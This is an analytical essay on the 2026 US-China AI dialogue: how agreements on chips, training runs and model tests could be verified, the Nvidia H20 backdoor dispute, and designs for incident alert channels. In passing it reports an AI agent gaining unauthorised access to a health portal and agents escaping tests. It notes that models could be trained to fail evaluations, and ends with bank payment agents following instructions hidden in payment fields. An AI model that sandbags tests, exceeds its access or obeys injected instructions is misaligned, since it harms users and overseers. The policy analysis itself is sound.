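This reply answers the case against a modest exchange, but it offers little to anyone who wants the talks to restrain either country. It also does not remove the risk to secrets, which some American supporters see as a benefit. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks would show Americans where Chinese AI was heading. Without them, she said, the United States would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade a sceptical senator, but it would also confirm a Chinese official's suspicions.

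### The case against an American agenda

Chinese experts mostly want talks, but some object to discussing AI on American terms. AI Safety in China quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai as saying that China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. The columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times, expects a few toothless clauses on risk and no American concessions on technology. He thinks Washington wants global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

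The objection has merit because whoever defines the danger largely decides whose products look dangerous. Chinese developers would have the most to change if the main danger were criminals downloading capable models, but American companies would if it were autonomous agents escaping their tests, since OpenAI's agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, defined the danger in a way that suited his government when he wrote in September that certain countries could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons.

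Refusing to take part would not solve this problem, however. Xiao concedes that Beijing has not publicly set out its own agenda or objectives for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape most of the items. China could propose escaped agents as the first subject and ask for equal exchanges of incident reports and test methods, which Cai supports. By 2024, Chinese institutions had independently identified the danger that AI could help with biological and cyber weapons, so it is hard to dismiss as an American invention. Discussing such dangers would not oblige China to adopt an American remedy.

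### Whether finance and non-state threats are easier to discuss

Both of Sullivan's subjects touch existing disputes, though they look less contentious than chips or military AI. Finance is difficult partly because the US Treasury secretary, Bessent, leads the AI dialogue while also managing economic relations with China and administering financial sanctions, which can cut a foreign bank off from the dollar. In August 2026 he met the governor of China's central bank, Pan Gongsheng, to discuss sanctions related to Iran. Treasury was then targeting networks that included Chinese and Hong Kong firms. A Chinese official who told Treasury which banks were most vulnerable to a cyberattack would be telling the department that chooses targets for sanctions.

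American officials also worry about sharing security information with China. In December 2024 Treasury told Congress that hackers backed by the Chinese state had broken into its computers, an accusation China denied. Treasury staff could still warn Chinese counterparts about a criminal attack in progress, but they would be reluctant to describe their own defences.

The governments disagree about who counts as a non-state actor. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of a Chinese company, i-Soon, with hacking both on the orders of Chinese security agencies and on their own initiative. A promise to act together against private hackers would be hard to apply to people who also hack for a government. The two governments also disagree about which groups are terrorists. In 2020 the United States removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, which China blames for attacks in Xinjiang,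 from one of its terrorism lists.

Open models are also a source of commercial dispute, because Chinese developers compete by releasing them and could see Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors as an attack on that strategy.

The two governments distrust each other on biological weapons, even though the subject does not involve chips or sanctions. They have accused each other over the origin of Covid-19, and American officials have questioned whether China complies with the treaty banning such weapons. Talks on pathogens would have to avoid both disputes, which would be easier if officials kept to measures such as DNA screening, which do not require either country to explain what its own laboratories have done.

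## Why promises about AI are hard to verify

Governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each can verify what the other is doing. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles during the Cold War partly because each could count the other's. Sullivan expects promises about AI to be harder to verify, for five reasons. Officials cannot count algorithms as they count warheads. The same model can be used for both peaceful and violent ends. The danger comes from non-state actors and AI systems themselves as well as from states. In the United States, competing private companies build the technology. Experts also disagree about how capable AI will become and how soon.

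### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear negotiators also avoided counting what they could not see. The US-Soviet agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers but not warheads, because satellites could photograph silos but not the inside of a missile. The closest equivalent to a silo in AI is the specialised chip, which governments could count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. But chips, unlike silos, have many uses, and those in a data centre may be training a model to hack banks or recommending films.

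The line between peaceful and military use is also less clear in nuclear technology than Sullivan suggests, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Still, inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, whereas no measurement of a model's weights can show whether its owner will use the model to repair software or attack it.

Promises to keep dangerous AI models away from terrorists and other non-state actors are easier to verify in one way, because terrorists threaten both governments and each usually wants to keep its promise. But neither government controls every company and laboratory, so one may still fail, and the other would then have to decide whether the failure was deliberate.

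Private ownership of AI companies is a smaller obstacle to verification than it looks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants in many countries, including the United States and China. AI companies have more valuable secrets to protect during a visit, but they also employ many people who might report a violation.

Sullivan's point about uncertainty is more serious. New START, the 2010 treaty between the US and Russia, capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads, and that number meant much the same ten years later. The EU's AI law places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, or roughly a thousandfold in five years. Developers also keep finding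 ways to get the same ability from less computing. A limit on training would therefore need frequent revision, and each revision would require another negotiation.

### What an inspector would have to see

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides an inspector's work into two tasks. The first is to confirm what a government declares, for example that a developer trained a model as described and that the model has the claimed properties. The second is to rule out anything the government has not declared, such as secret work in a known data centre or a secret data centre.

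| What to check | What the inspector needs to know | How someone could conceal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How many exist, where they are and who controls them | Keep some in an undeclared building |
| Training runs | How much computing and what data the developer used | Misreport a run or divide it among sites |
| Model weights | Whether the declared model is the one in use | Keep a second copy |
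| Test results | What the model can do without its safeguards | Choose easy tests or train the model to fail them |
| Deployment | Who uses the model and for what | Use it privately in a company or an army |

Weights are the hardest of these to control. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors watched, and each missile destroyed reduced its owner's arsenal by one. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit on a single hard drive, so a company could delete one copy in front of inspectors and secretly keep another. An agreement to destroy a model would therefore be almost impossible to verify, which is why most proposals focus on chips and large training runs.

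### When cheating pays

The more tempting it is to cheat on an agreement, the better the checks need to be. Suppose a government gets nothing extra from keeping the agreement, gains G if it cheats undetected, and loses L if the other government catches it. If the chance of detection is p, its average gain from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, so it does better by keeping the agreement when p is greater than G/(G + L).

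If G is 4 and L is 1, the chance of detection must exceed 80 per cent. If G is 1 and L is 4, 20 per cent is enough. Punishment can partly replace inspection. With G at 1, a milder response that cuts L from 4 to 1 raises the required chance of detection from 20 to 50 per cent. The 2015 promise on commercial hacking is consistent with this, since the fall in break-ins coincided with threats of prosecution and sanctions.

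The formula leaves out timing. If inspectors discover a secret training run a year after it finished, the cheating government may already have gained most of the benefit and still have the model. The formula also holds only if the other government acts on what it finds, and officials may hesitate to accuse a rival on doubtful evidence or just before a summit.

Nobody can put reliable numbers on G and L for real agreements, but it is possible to say roughly which ones tempt governments most.

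| Possible agreement | Gain from cheating in secret | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | Very large, if cheating gives one country a decisive lead | Inspection of all large data centres and a search for hidden ones |
| Tests of closed models before use | Moderate, mainly a few months saved | Access to the model or to trustworthy test results |
| Tests of open-weight models before release | Small, because others can examine the model afterwards | Tests on the published weights |
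| Screening of DNA orders | Small | Occasional test orders to suppliers |
| Exchange of test methods | Almost none | The recipient tries the method |

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons belongs near the bottom of this table. The chance of detecting a violation is low, but neither government wants to commit one, so G is close to zero and the promise needed no inspection. A limit on training is the opposite case, and researchers have designed most of their verification methods for it.

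### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Under an inspection regime, each government would first list its chips by serial number and location. Inspectors would then visit the sites and check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the chips at a large site were missing or fake, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

The inspectors would have to be able to recognise fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) advises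 inspectors to check the credentials of the people who meet them and make sure the equipment works.

Governments could track new chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips and that only three companies make the high-speed memory those chips need. But China's own chip factories would also have to accept inspectors, and the two governments would have to account for existing chips. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough to fill 45 sites of 10,000 chips each.

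Satellites can find a site with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and an installation of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container. One automatic classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, and the four it missed were all below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think inspectors could rule out that a government was deliberately hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

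AI work will become easier to hide if developers need fewer chips for the same result. If the number needed for a given ability halved every year, work that fills a 100,000-chip site today would fit in a 10,000-chip site after a little over three years.

Inspecting data centres requires no new technology, and Ansari rates it as usable now. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often make up for technical methods that do not exist yet. The difficulty is political, because the US would have to let Chinese inspectors into the data centres of OpenAI or Anthropic, and China would have to let American inspectors into those of Alibaba and Huawei.

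### Records of training

Inspectors can count a developer's chips and still not know what they were used for. Under one proposal, the developer's computers would save the model's state at regular intervals during training, with a note of the data they had just used. They would then send the inspectors a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Later, the inspectors would choose a few stretches of the training at random and repeat them on computers that both countries trust. If the results did not match the record, the record would be false. Inspectors could also use power meters to check whether the declared work explained all the electricity the site had used.

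A cheater could try to fake records that pass a check repeating only part of the work, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A developer could also stay under a limit on training and improve the model in other ways, such as distilling a stronger model into it or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Ansari therefore places these verification methods among those that still need research.

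Cruder signs of activity, such as power use and network traffic, are easier to collect. Software that examines them has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but in data centres whose owners were not trying to deceive anyone. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic on the cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The recording would provide evidence of how the site had used its chips, but inspectors would still have to work out whether the agreement allowed that use.

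*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that none of these records covers a secret data centre. If the two governments do not trust the monitoring even at declared sites, the last resort is to turn the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm that they are off. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this would make restraint much more expensive, because the chips could not run existing models for paying customers either.

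### Checks built into chips

Timing a chip's replies can help to verify where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and measures how long it takes to answer using a secret key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres and cannot be in Shenzhen. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delay.

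Relaying the request to a distant chip only adds to the delay, so a smuggler would need to extract the chip's key and have another device respond. Keeping the chip disconnected is a simpler way to avoid the check. Even a genuine response doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

Specialists broadly agree that this is the most practical of the new methods. Tavenner reports that researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared it with physical inspection in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar. Specialists disagree about some alternatives. Avellar and Grunewald give a high rating to asking owners to mail back randomly chosen chips at short notice, but the CSET researchers do not consider inspection by mail secure enough.

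More ambitious designs would build a meter into the chip to count its calculations, or make the chip stop working unless its licence is renewed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread. A government that wanted to avoid these features could keep using its old chips in the meantime.

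### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The possibility of such checks caused a dispute in 2025. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with American export limits. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to control a device.

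The regulator did not report finding a backdoor itself. It cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). It also mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Two members of Congress had introduced a bill on this, the Chip Security Act, that May, but it had not moved forward.

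Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that building remote controls into chips would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty in Chinese law. But Chinese authorities also urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China also had a commercial reason for this advice, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

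Later events made part of the Chinese suspicion look reasonable. Nvidia developed optional software that can show which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. The American chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These events don't show that Nvidia had secretly put a tracker or switch in the H20, but they do show why a Chinese official might not rely on a public denial.

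Beijing was unlikely to accept tracking that served American export controls, so a check for both countries to rely on would have to be designed differently. Baker and colleagues describe devices outside the chip that record data passing between chips. Engineers from both sides could examine these devices before installation. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, so that neither government could turn off the other's computers on its own. Most of the equipment they describe does not exist yet.

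### Tests on a sealed model

A developer may be willing to let others test a model but not to hand over its weights. In principle, it could load the model into a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read. The hardware would issue a signed statement identifying the model by its hash. Testers would then submit questions and receive scores without seeing the weights, and the developer would not see the questions.

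The result would apply only to that model on that test. A developer could have one version tested and use another, unless inspectors could also check the hash of the model in use. The developer could also train the model to do badly on questions that look like a test. Attackers have repeatedly broken earlier kinds of protected computing, in some cases by observing how much power a processor used. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the protection on AI chips did not yet cover several chips at once. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 20 chips, so the method was not ready for frontier models.

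### Whistleblowers and intelligence

People can report violations that no device would record. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need little new technology. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

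The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that at least one will report it. If each person independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would be 78 per cent for a project with 300 people and 22 per cent for one with 50. A government can lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and punishing leaks. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese programme would risk a long prison sentence, and an American who reported a classified programme would also risk prison.

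Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's permission by intercepting messages, recruiting informants or breaking into computers. But publishing the evidence may expose its source, and other countries have little reason to believe an accusation without seeing the evidence.

### What the methods could achieve together

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three use technology inside the chips or attached to them, and three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence. If each layer had a 25 per cent chance of exposing a violation and worked independently of the others, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 82 per cent, just above the 80 per cent needed when G is 4 and L is 1.

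A government that hid an entire data centre could avoid all the devices at declared sites. With only the three layers that rely on people left, the chance of detection would fall to 58 per cent. A limit on training would then fail to deter cheating where cheating is most valuable. The figures are invented, but they show why Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search for hidden sites the part of verification most likely to fail.

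More searching also produces more false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that use at least 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 advanced chips. A method that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would raise 100 to 300 false alarms. Two governments that already suspect each other could easily mistake some of these for proof of cheating.

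### What could be checked about trading systems

Financial supervisors can already see much of what trading programs do in their own markets. American regulators have a central record of orders for shares and options. Since October 2024, China has required people who trade by program to report to the exchanges before they start trading and to include details of their software. These records can show that many firms sold at the same moment, but not how their programs would respond to a new kind of crisis.

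Neither government would let the other inspect its trading firms' code, which is among the firms' most valuable secrets. But each could check the other's protective rules without seeing that code. Exchanges publish their rules for halting trading, and anyone can see when a halt happens. American exchanges halted share trading four times in March 2020. In January 2016, China's new rules halted trading on two days in one week and seemed to make the selling worse, so the authorities suspended them. The two governments could usefully compare these experiences and confirm the facts from public records.

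Dependence on shared AI suppliers is harder to check from outside. If Chinese officials said that no large Chinese bank relied on a single model for its credit decisions, American officials would mostly have to take their word for it. But they would have little to gain from lying, because a government that secretly left its own banks fragile would suffer first in a crisis. It would mainly be tempted to hide a weakness that an attacker might use, and it could do that by declining to answer rather than lying. The verification problem is therefore small for finance, as long as the two governments exchange rules and experience and do not try to limit each other's trading.

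### What could be checked about released models

Safeguards on open-weight models are the easiest to verify. Once a developer publishes the weights, officials in either country can download them, remove the refusals and run any test they like on their own computers. They do not need permission, and the developer cannot tell when they are testing.

This check is weak because it comes after release, but it can still deter a developer or government that cares about its reputation, because independent laboratories can repeat the tests and publish the results. To make a promise to test before release verifiable, the developer could also send the other government a hash of the weights and a hash of its test report some weeks in advance, which would reveal neither. Once both files were published, the other government could check them against the hashes and repeat the tests. A false report would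 then probably be discovered, although failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

Promises about closed models are much harder to check. Outside testers see only the answers that the company's service gives them, and the company can change the model or its filters at any time. It could also give suspected testers a more cautious version. Chinese officials have even less evidence, because the leading American companies do not serve mainland China.

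The easy check would therefore apply mostly to China, whose companies publish more of their best models. Beijing could reasonably ask the United States for something comparable, such as test results for closed American models from a tester that both governments accept. Until sealed tests work on frontier models, China would be offering its models and getting documents in return.

### Which research rivals can share

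The two countries could work on better verification methods together, even before they agree on anything to verify. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, looked for technical work that rivals can share at an acceptable risk. They considered four ways in which cooperation could go wrong:

- it could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere
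- it could help the rival more than one's own country
- it could expose sensitive information
- it could give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor

Researchers judged it less risky to study verification and write shared protocols than to build joint infrastructure or develop tests together. A method for proving how much computing a developer used does little to make models more capable, and protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what both sides already know. Shared computers could be used for harm as well as research, and tests for dangerous abilities can reveal both secrets and ways to get more out of a model.

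Verification research carries some risk too. Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security and the weaknesses of its hardware, and an engineer could build in a flaw that later lets one country fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. Some Cold War precedents are encouraging. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together to test methods of verifying nuclear explosions, which helped later arms control. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, which limited what they could learn.

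The study rests on its authors' judgment, and all of them worked at Western institutions, so Chinese researchers might rank the risks differently. Its result also complicates the case for exchanging test methods, because an exchange that needs almost no verification can still give away secrets. The two governments could reduce that risk by sharing a test's procedure but not its sensitive questions. For example, testers in both countries could run the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the reason without discussing weapons.

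## Official channels for warnings, from the 2024 financial contact list to the 2026 AI incident channel

A government can warn a rival of an emergency without trusting it or inspecting anything, if its officials can reach the right counterpart in time. The United States and China have agreed on two channels they could use to warn each other about an AI failure at their banks. Their finance officials exchanged emergency contacts in August 2024, and their presidents agreed on a separate channel for AI incidents in September 2026.

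### The Financial Working Group and its contact lists

Janet Yellen, Biden's Treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng set up the Financial Working Group in September 2023. Brent Neiman, an assistant secretary at Treasury, led it with Xuan Changneng, a deputy governor of the People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank.

At the group's fifth meeting, in Shanghai on 15 and 16 August 2024, Treasury and the PBOC exchanged letters about coordination in times of financial stress. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT*, the letters were meant to strengthen "appropriate information sharing" and reduce each side's uncertainty about how the other would manage a crisis or close a failing bank. The officials also exchanged "key points of contact" to use during financial stress or "operational resilience issues". Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep working through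 an outage or a cyberattack, such as the ransomware attack on ICBC's New York brokerage nine months earlier.

The Chinese account matches the American one on the main points. An article on the website of China's State Council says the two institutions signed documents on financial stability and exchanged lists of liaison officers. Lee's *US-China financial working group seek to 'strengthen' cooperation in times of stress* quotes the PBOC as saying the lists would keep communication "timely and smooth" when financial institutions faced operational risks. Both governments therefore confirmed that the contacts cover technical breakdowns as well as market panics.

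Neither account reproduces the letters or mentions a duty to report any particular event. An official can use the lists to find out whom to call, but whether to call is entirely up to that official.

In June and July 2024, U.S. and Chinese specialists shared information on operational resilience and on how they would handle the failure of a hypothetical giant bank. The group held its sixth meeting in Washington on 28 October, where its leaders heard the results of a technical exercise on communication during banking stress, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2024) of that meeting. Rehearsal makes officials more likely to call each other when needed and to understand each other when they do.

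None of these accounts mentions AI. The Chinese list of topics for the August meeting includes "financial technology", which could cover AI, and specialists discussing how banks survive outages may have talked about AI software. But there is no public evidence that anyone in the group discussed an AI failure.

It is unclear what became of the group. Yellen and Neiman left office with the Biden administration in January 2025, while He Lifeng stayed and now leads China's economic talks with Yellen's successor, Scott Bessent. The Chinese reports of those talks in September and November 2026 do not mention the group, nor does the White House's fact sheet from the May summit, though it may still exist. Bessent met the PBOC's governor in August 2026, so the two institutions that exchanged the letters were still in contact. The contact lists may be less useful now, since officials change jobs and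 the lists may not have been updated, but either government could check with a test call.

### How official AI talks resumed in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold official talks on AI. At first only China formally announced the agreement, in a foreign ministry statement on 19 May that Xinhua reported. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

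The American confirmation came in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Bessent made his remark about non-state actors on CNBC, where he also said the two governments would "set up a protocol" for best practices. His comments were the clearest official support that either of Sullivan's two subjects had received. Trump was less definite on Fox News, saying that he wanted "some guardrails" on AI but that they were hard to propose to a competitor.

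The first official meeting on AI under Trump took place on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they met at the headquarters of JPMorgan, which lent the space but did not take part. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and presented this as a line of communication, not a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded.

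The Chinese officials confirmed much less. Li called the talks "not bad" and said AI had been one of the subjects. The official readout, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one short sentence on AI and does not mention Bessent's proposal. At a briefing four days later, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster's report of the briefing names He and Bessent as the lead officials for AI.

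Diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, but finance and trade officials now run the AI dialogue. Their ministries can make decisions about banks, though this does not necessarily mean that the officials discuss AI in banks.

China accepted the American proposal within a week. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published nearly identical commitments to hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and says the next exchange would take place "by" November. The Chinese text uses "AI" and has "in" November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*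 that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese government did not use it in its English text.

During the visit Xi also proposed that the two countries "guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That wording would cover misuse by terrorists and criminals, though he named neither. The two sides separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

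Progress after that is harder to follow. China publicly endorsed the dialogue on 28 September as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Bessent, Greer and He spoke by video on 6 November. Xinhua's *Vice primer ministro chino mantiene videollamada con secretario del Tesoro* (2026) reports that China expressed serious concern about new American economic restrictions but does not mention AI.

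In his fullest account so far of what he wanted, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

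Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting, Xi calls for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

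The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China confirmed this, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons. But Xi's published words are about AI in general, and neither government put a military commitment in writing after the summit.

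| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in May to hold an AI dialogue | Interviews only | Foreign ministry statement |
| Discussion of AI in New York | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Proposal there for mutual alerts | Confirmed | Missing from the readout |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Keeping models from non-state actors | Bessent's stated aim | Xi mentioned "misuse or malicious use" |
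| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's expectation | "Risks and benefits" only |
| Humans in military decisions that use AI | Agreement, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general |

The commerce ministry treats the New York talks as the dialogue's first session, and both governments' promise of a "next exchange" implies the same. By the end of November, there was no public report that officials had held that next exchange as a separate meeting. The governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, or the session may be late. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

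### How an incident channel works

Berkowitz notes that the September agreement leaves open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has published one possible design. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four jobs:

- agreeing on definitions of AI risks and incidents
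- sharing information routinely about risks, incidents and domestic rules
- setting procedures for notifying each other of an incident
- consulting afterwards about what happened

A coordinating group would oversee civilian and military subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that behaves unexpectedly near a foreign ship. The governments would introduce all this in phases.

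Godek and Elmgren take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from it. The maritime talks support this only in part. They have lasted more than a quarter of a century, but China suspended them, along with other talks, in protest at Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the officers did not meet again until 2024.

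An incident channel has to work at five stages, and a failure at any one of them can make the others useless.

The first stage is detection, and the company that built or uses an AI system will usually notice a problem before any government does. It may not report the problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Australian officials did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age. Even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would not have carried a warning in those three months. Each government therefore needs domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents quickly.

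Next, an official has to decide whether the incident meets the threshold for a report. If the threshold is too low, routine faults fill the channel and the people at the other end stop paying attention, but setting it too high means the warning comes after the damage. The American proposal, national security events, sets a high threshold. It is also vague, since officials often cannot tell at the start whether an incident threatens national security.

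The 1971 Soviet-American agreement on nuclear accidents requires each government to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation. Because this includes unexplained incidents, officials cannot wait until they understand the cause. The threshold for reporting an AI incident could likewise depend on visible effects, such as how many essential services have stopped and whether the trouble could cross a border.

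The third consideration is the form of the message. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about 12 hours to reach Washington in readable form. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line the following year. It connected teleprinters, although Berkowitz reports that some people have likened the new AI channel to that "red telephone". The line's designers preferred text because a written message is harder to misunderstand and gives the recipient time to translate it and consult others. In 1987 the two countries added risk reduction centres, which exchange messages in agreed formats. A format for AI incidents could have fields for the system involved, the time, the effects, whether the problem is spreading, what the recipient should do now, and what the sender does not yet know.

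At the fourth stage, someone with authority has to receive the message. A duty officer who cannot wake a minister or instruct a regulator cannot act on it. Operators of the Moscow line sent test messages every hour to find broken links before an emergency. Testing would not have stopped China from refusing American military calls in 2023, but a rule requiring each side to acknowledge messages, even if it would not discuss them, would make silence a clear breach.

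In the last stage, follow-up, the sender updates the message, announces when the danger has passed and later explains the cause. Under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies met every year to review recent encounters. They could also use these meetings to adjust the rules, and rules for AI will need adjusting more often than those for ships did.

### A payments failure in both countries

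A hypothetical case shows how the two channels could work together. Suppose several banks in China and the United States use AI agents to check outgoing payments and correct mistakes. Different software companies built the agents by adapting the same open-weight model. No company has a list of everyone who uses that model, so no company can warn them all. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of New York.

| Beijing | New York | What happens |
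|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Sunday 20:00 | Agents at four Chinese banks start to reject valid payments and send others twice |
| 10:00 | 21:00 | The banks switch the agents off and staff process payments by hand |
| 11:00 | 22:00 | The PBOC learns that the four agents share one model |
| 20:00 | Monday 07:00 | Engineers find the cause |
| 22:00 | 09:00 | American banks start their busiest hours with agents built on the same model |

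At 11:00 in Beijing, nobody knows whether the cause is a malfunction or a hijacking. In a malfunction, the model is misreading a new payment message format that came into use that morning. In a hijacking, an attacker has sent many small payments with instructions hidden in the payment description field, and the agents have followed them.

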